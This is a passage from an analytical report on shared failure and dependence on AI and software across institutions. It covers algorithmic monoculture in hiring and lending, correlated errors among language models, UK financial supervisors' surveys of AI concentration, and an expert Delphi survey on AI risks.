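The time it took to correct these faults had little to do with how hard the technology was to understand. The victims of Horizon, which was conventional software, waited longest, while OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in days even though nobody could fully explain the learned model. In the Horizon and Dutch cases, much of the opacity came from organisations that kept information from the people they accused, did not pass it on to the officials who needed it, or refused to believe evidence against their own systems. The courts that were supposed to check these organisations' decisions then relied on the same assumptions.

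A rule against learned models would therefore not have prevented the Horizon scandal. Defendants needed a right to see the records of known errors, and the Post Office should not have been able to dismiss the investigators examining its software.

Learned models are not necessarily the smaller danger, because a case is recorded only after someone notices the fault, and subtle faults in learned models may be the hardest to notice. Such models can also make organisations more opaque. The Post Office's claim that Horizon was accurate failed once experts could show a court specific bugs. An agency using a learned model could truthfully say that nobody knows exactly why a claimant got a high score, and a court might have no specific bug to look for.

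An explanation can help an institution regain control of a system, or help an accused person clear their name. The Chicago exchange and OpenAI regained control without a full explanation, because they had a warning sign and a way to stop or go back. Someone accused of theft or fraud can't be cleared that way. They need to know what the system did in their case, and they need a court or an official willing to act on that information.

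GPT-4o and CrowdStrike are the clearest examples of claim A, that audits, explanations and monitoring miss important faults, because both operators had tested their systems and published what the tests missed. The evidence for claim B is weaker. CrowdStrike's customers could not replace its software in a morning, but none of these reports measured whether people had become less able to work without their systems.

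The CrowdStrike outage and the Flash Crash both support Claim C, that failures are shared across institutions, but through different mechanisms. CrowdStrike's customers failed together because they used the same product, and more variety among suppliers would have limited the damage. In the Flash Crash, firms with different algorithms reacted to the same market and to one another, so variety alone would not have protected them. Counting how many institutions use the same supplier can therefore understate the risk.

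## Surveys and measurements of shared dependence

Counting the institutions that share a supplier can also overstate the risk, because they may use its products for different decisions or check the output in different ways. Claim C, that failures are shared across institutions, depends mainly on whether their errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

### Ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good loan applicants, meaning people who would have repaid. Someone whom one lender rejects can try the next, so the errors do most harm to people whom all ten reject. Their number depends heavily on how the lenders make their decisions:

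| How the lenders decide | Chance that all ten reject the same good applicant |
|---|---|
| Each has its own model, and errors are independent | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Three share a model, the other seven have their own, and errors are otherwise independent | About 1 in 26 billion |
| Each has its own model, but all find the same 10% of good applicants hard to judge and reject half of them | About 1 in 10,000 |
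| All ten use a shared model for the same 30% of applicants and decide independently on the rest | About 1.5% |
| All ten use one model for everyone | 5% |

As with the ten benefits agencies, each institution's own error rate is the same under every arrangement, so the arrangements can't be told apart from that rate alone. The 1.5% is 0.3 × 0.05, plus a negligible amount for the other applicants. The 30% might be people with short credit histories, whom every lender refers to the same outside model.

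If three of the ten lenders buy a shared model, it makes about 30% of all decisions. If all ten use it for the same 30% of applicants, its share of decisions is also about 30%, but rejection by every lender is nearly 400 million times more likely than in the first case. A supplier's market share is therefore little help in estimating the risk of shared failure unless one also knows which decisions depend on that supplier.

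Errors can coincide even without a shared model. If every lender has trouble judging people with irregular incomes, rejection by all of them can be a billion times more likely than if their errors were independent. More suppliers would not help these applicants much, so researchers who find coinciding errors need to know whether the models are alike or the cases are hard.

### A better algorithm with worse results

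In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A firm that chooses a model sees its own results but not how its choice affects other firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still all end up worse off.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

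Suppose only one of three applicants is suitable. A recruiter ranks that person first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm is better, with 60%, 20% and 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the suitable person whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 80% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that goes first succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, the other firm has a 62.5% chance, because its recruiter may have ranked the suitable person first (50%) or second, behind the person just hired (12.5%). The chance that one of the firms hires the suitable person is therefore 50% + 0.5 × 62.5%, or about 81%. Unlike a second look at the same ranking, a second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

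Here is one firm's chance of hiring the suitable person, before it knows who goes first:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each one's chance falls from 40.6% to 40%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first person in either ranking must still be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem does not cover every better algorithm. If the algorithm in the example ranked the suitable person first 70% of the time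 and second 15%, both firms would gain from sharing it.

"Social welfare" in the paper's title means the total quality of the people the firms hire. It leaves out the interests of applicants whom both firms reject. The result doesn't depend on a fault or a sudden shock, so the danger it describes is different from the CrowdStrike outage.

Two later papers suggest that the loss is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can freely choose whether to share. In its simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged the estimates of many separate ones performed best. Separate algorithms performed almost as well, and an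 ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse.

This is a good reply to the claim that sharing must make decisions worse on average, but an averaged algorithm can still produce shared failures. If it cut the ten lenders' error rate from 5% to 2%, each would wrongly reject far fewer people, but all ten would reject the same 2%, who would have nowhere else to apply.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

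Lenders that buy from different suppliers may still share errors if the suppliers' models are alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers that two public leaderboards had collected. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | Actual average agreement |
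|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

When two models both answer a HELM question incorrectly, they would choose the same wrong answer 33% of the time by chance, because each question has three wrong options. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them.

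*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether models that share components also produce similar outcomes. Kim and colleagues later found some evidence that they do. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 8 points higher between models with the same basic architecture, with other differences held constant. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Institutions that each choose the best available model may therefore end up with similar ones.

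Random choice is a low standard of comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models may make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of them. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same answer. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, and when the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error.

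*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. It then compares this share with the share expected given the two models' error rates and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

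For example, suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 36% of questions and both on 4%, so both would be wrong in 11% of the cases where either is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the two models would be expected to give the same wrong answer in about 5.6% of those cases. A higher share would suggest that they have something in common that the others lack. This comparison is useful for choosing two models to check each other, but its baseline already includes mistakes common to all models, which are the most likely to affect a whole industry.

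Agreement on wrong answers also has little meaning for yes-or-no decisions, because two lenders that both wrongly reject someone have necessarily made the same mistake. The important measure is how often both are wrong about the same person. If each lender has a 5% error rate, this happens in 0.25% of cases when their errors are independent and in at most 5%, when their errors always coincide.

Kim and colleagues came closer to such decisions by having 20 language models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 pairs themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between how they differed from the human ratings was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since an unfairly low human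 rating makes both models look too generous.

They then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% would get none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. Some applicants were unsuitable, so these percentages are not error rates. The simulation suggests that using different models reduces the overlap considerably but leaves much of it.

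The result changed in a second simulation, in which 30 firms each had to hire one of 60 applicants and moved down their lists when someone took another job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the most popular applicants had several offers to choose from. But with a single model, firms were least likely to hire the best applicants. Of the arrangements with language models, firms did best when they used the latest model from each company, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

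Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Sharing a model therefore helps people who have time for only a few applications, but it makes applying elsewhere less useful to people the model underrates.

Models that make similar errors are also less reliable checks on each other. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

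### What financial supervisors have counted

An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that AI pushes financial firms towards similar models, which makes markets calmer from day to day but more prone to crises. Firms that measure risk the same way will try to sell the same investments at the same time. Testing this fully would require data on firms' decisions, but supervisors mostly have surveys of the tools firms use and the suppliers they buy from.

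The most detailed is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published in October. The table combines figures from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) with those from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024):

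| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses supplied by third parties | About 33% | 39% |
| Share of cloud-provider relationships held by the three largest | 73% | 79% |
| Share of model-provider relationships held by the three largest | 44% | 54% |

Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that some of the apparent growth since the earlier survey may come from different respondents and somewhat different questions. The 2026 survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 that answered it in full, not the whole industry.

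The figure of 54% can exaggerate how close the industry is to a monoculture. If the three largest model providers had equal shares, two relationships picked at random would involve the same one of them about 10% of the time, compared with about 21% for cloud providers. Unequal shares or similarities between the providers' models would raise both numbers. Use is also concentrated. The ten respondents with the most AI reported 62% of all highly material systems, so a fault that affected only those ten firms could still matter to the whole industry.

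The survey gives clearer evidence that firms can't fully check what they buy. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In the 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Firms reported all this themselves and nobody tested their understanding, so a firm that had misunderstood its model could sincerely report understanding it deeply.

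Suppliers can also change many firms' systems at once. In February 2026, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, which brings together officials and people from industry, identified suppliers' short-notice updates as a potential source of correlated risk, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also thought that fast, autonomous systems could fail together even if the underlying models differ, much as different trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash. These views are informed opinion and not a count of such failures.

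### Use, dependence and tests of the alternative

Widespread use of AI does not establish dependence on it. A bank that uses AI to summarise meetings and one that could not process a loan without it both count towards the 86%. Among the firms that answered the survey in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommended actions and left the decision to a person. That person may still be unable to decide without the recommendation, having lost the necessary skill or never acquired it.

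Firms' attempts to do without a service are better evidence of dependence. Many firms classified their cloud services as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans, which set out how to leave a supplier. The other firms and their supervisors don't know whether those plans work.

A bank that passes a test of moving from one language model to another within a day is protected if its supplier goes bankrupt, but not if both models misjudge the same borrowers. The bank would also learn little from the test about a day when all of the supplier's customers have to move. If a provider with 18% of the market failed, the others would need about 22% more capacity to take on its customers. Members of the AI Consortium also worried that concentrated computing capacity could limit how firms respond in a crisis.

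Supervisors could test for dependence more directly by asking a model's ten largest users to switch it off for a day. The firms would decide a sample of old cases by hand or with another system, then report how many they finished and how many they got right. If all the firms used the same sample, supervisors could also measure how often they erred on the same cases.

In October 2026 the FCA said it expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A parliamentary committee has recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would let financial regulators oversee them directly. In April, Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*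 (2026) reported that the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions during the year.

The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in June on 12 proposed sound practices for adopting AI, covering governance and the stages of development and deployment. The practices are guidance for firms, so they provide no evidence of how dependent firms already are.

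Supervisors may have trouble keeping up with firms' use of AI. In a worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI. It also found that 40% of industry respondents had reached an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. A regulator can oversee a technology it hardly uses, but may find it harder to judge whether a firm's fallback is realistic.

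In many other industries, outsiders must rely on what companies choose to publish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so outsiders cannot infer from this estimate how many companies are unprepared.

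### What experts expect

Opinion surveys can cover dangers that nobody has yet been able to count. The most extensive recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including loss of human agency, over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

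For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert might assign 20% to level 2, 40% to level 3, 30% to level 4 and 10% to level 5, for an average severity of 3.3. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

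The experts rated every risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they do now and once assuming practical countermeasures. Under current practice, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the highest expected severity, at 3.49 each, and loss of human agency was not in the top five. With countermeasures, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe but only five more than 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its estimated chance lies between 5% and 10%.

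That is a high figure for a catastrophe within five years, but it is not a frequency. Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The definitions are especially hard to apply to loss of agency. Experts can compare a financial loss with a threshold in dollars, but they may disagree widely about how much control people must lose over their decisions before it counts as catastrophic.

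The 24 ratings also can't be treated as separate forecasts, because the risks overlap. A biological weapon made with AI, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Under current practice, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Only if these 18 were independent would that imply a chance of at least about 85% that one or more catastrophes happen by late 2030.

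The experts' judgements are not independent of one another either, because a Delphi study shows participants what the others think. This helps them correct misunderstandings, but not assumptions they all share.
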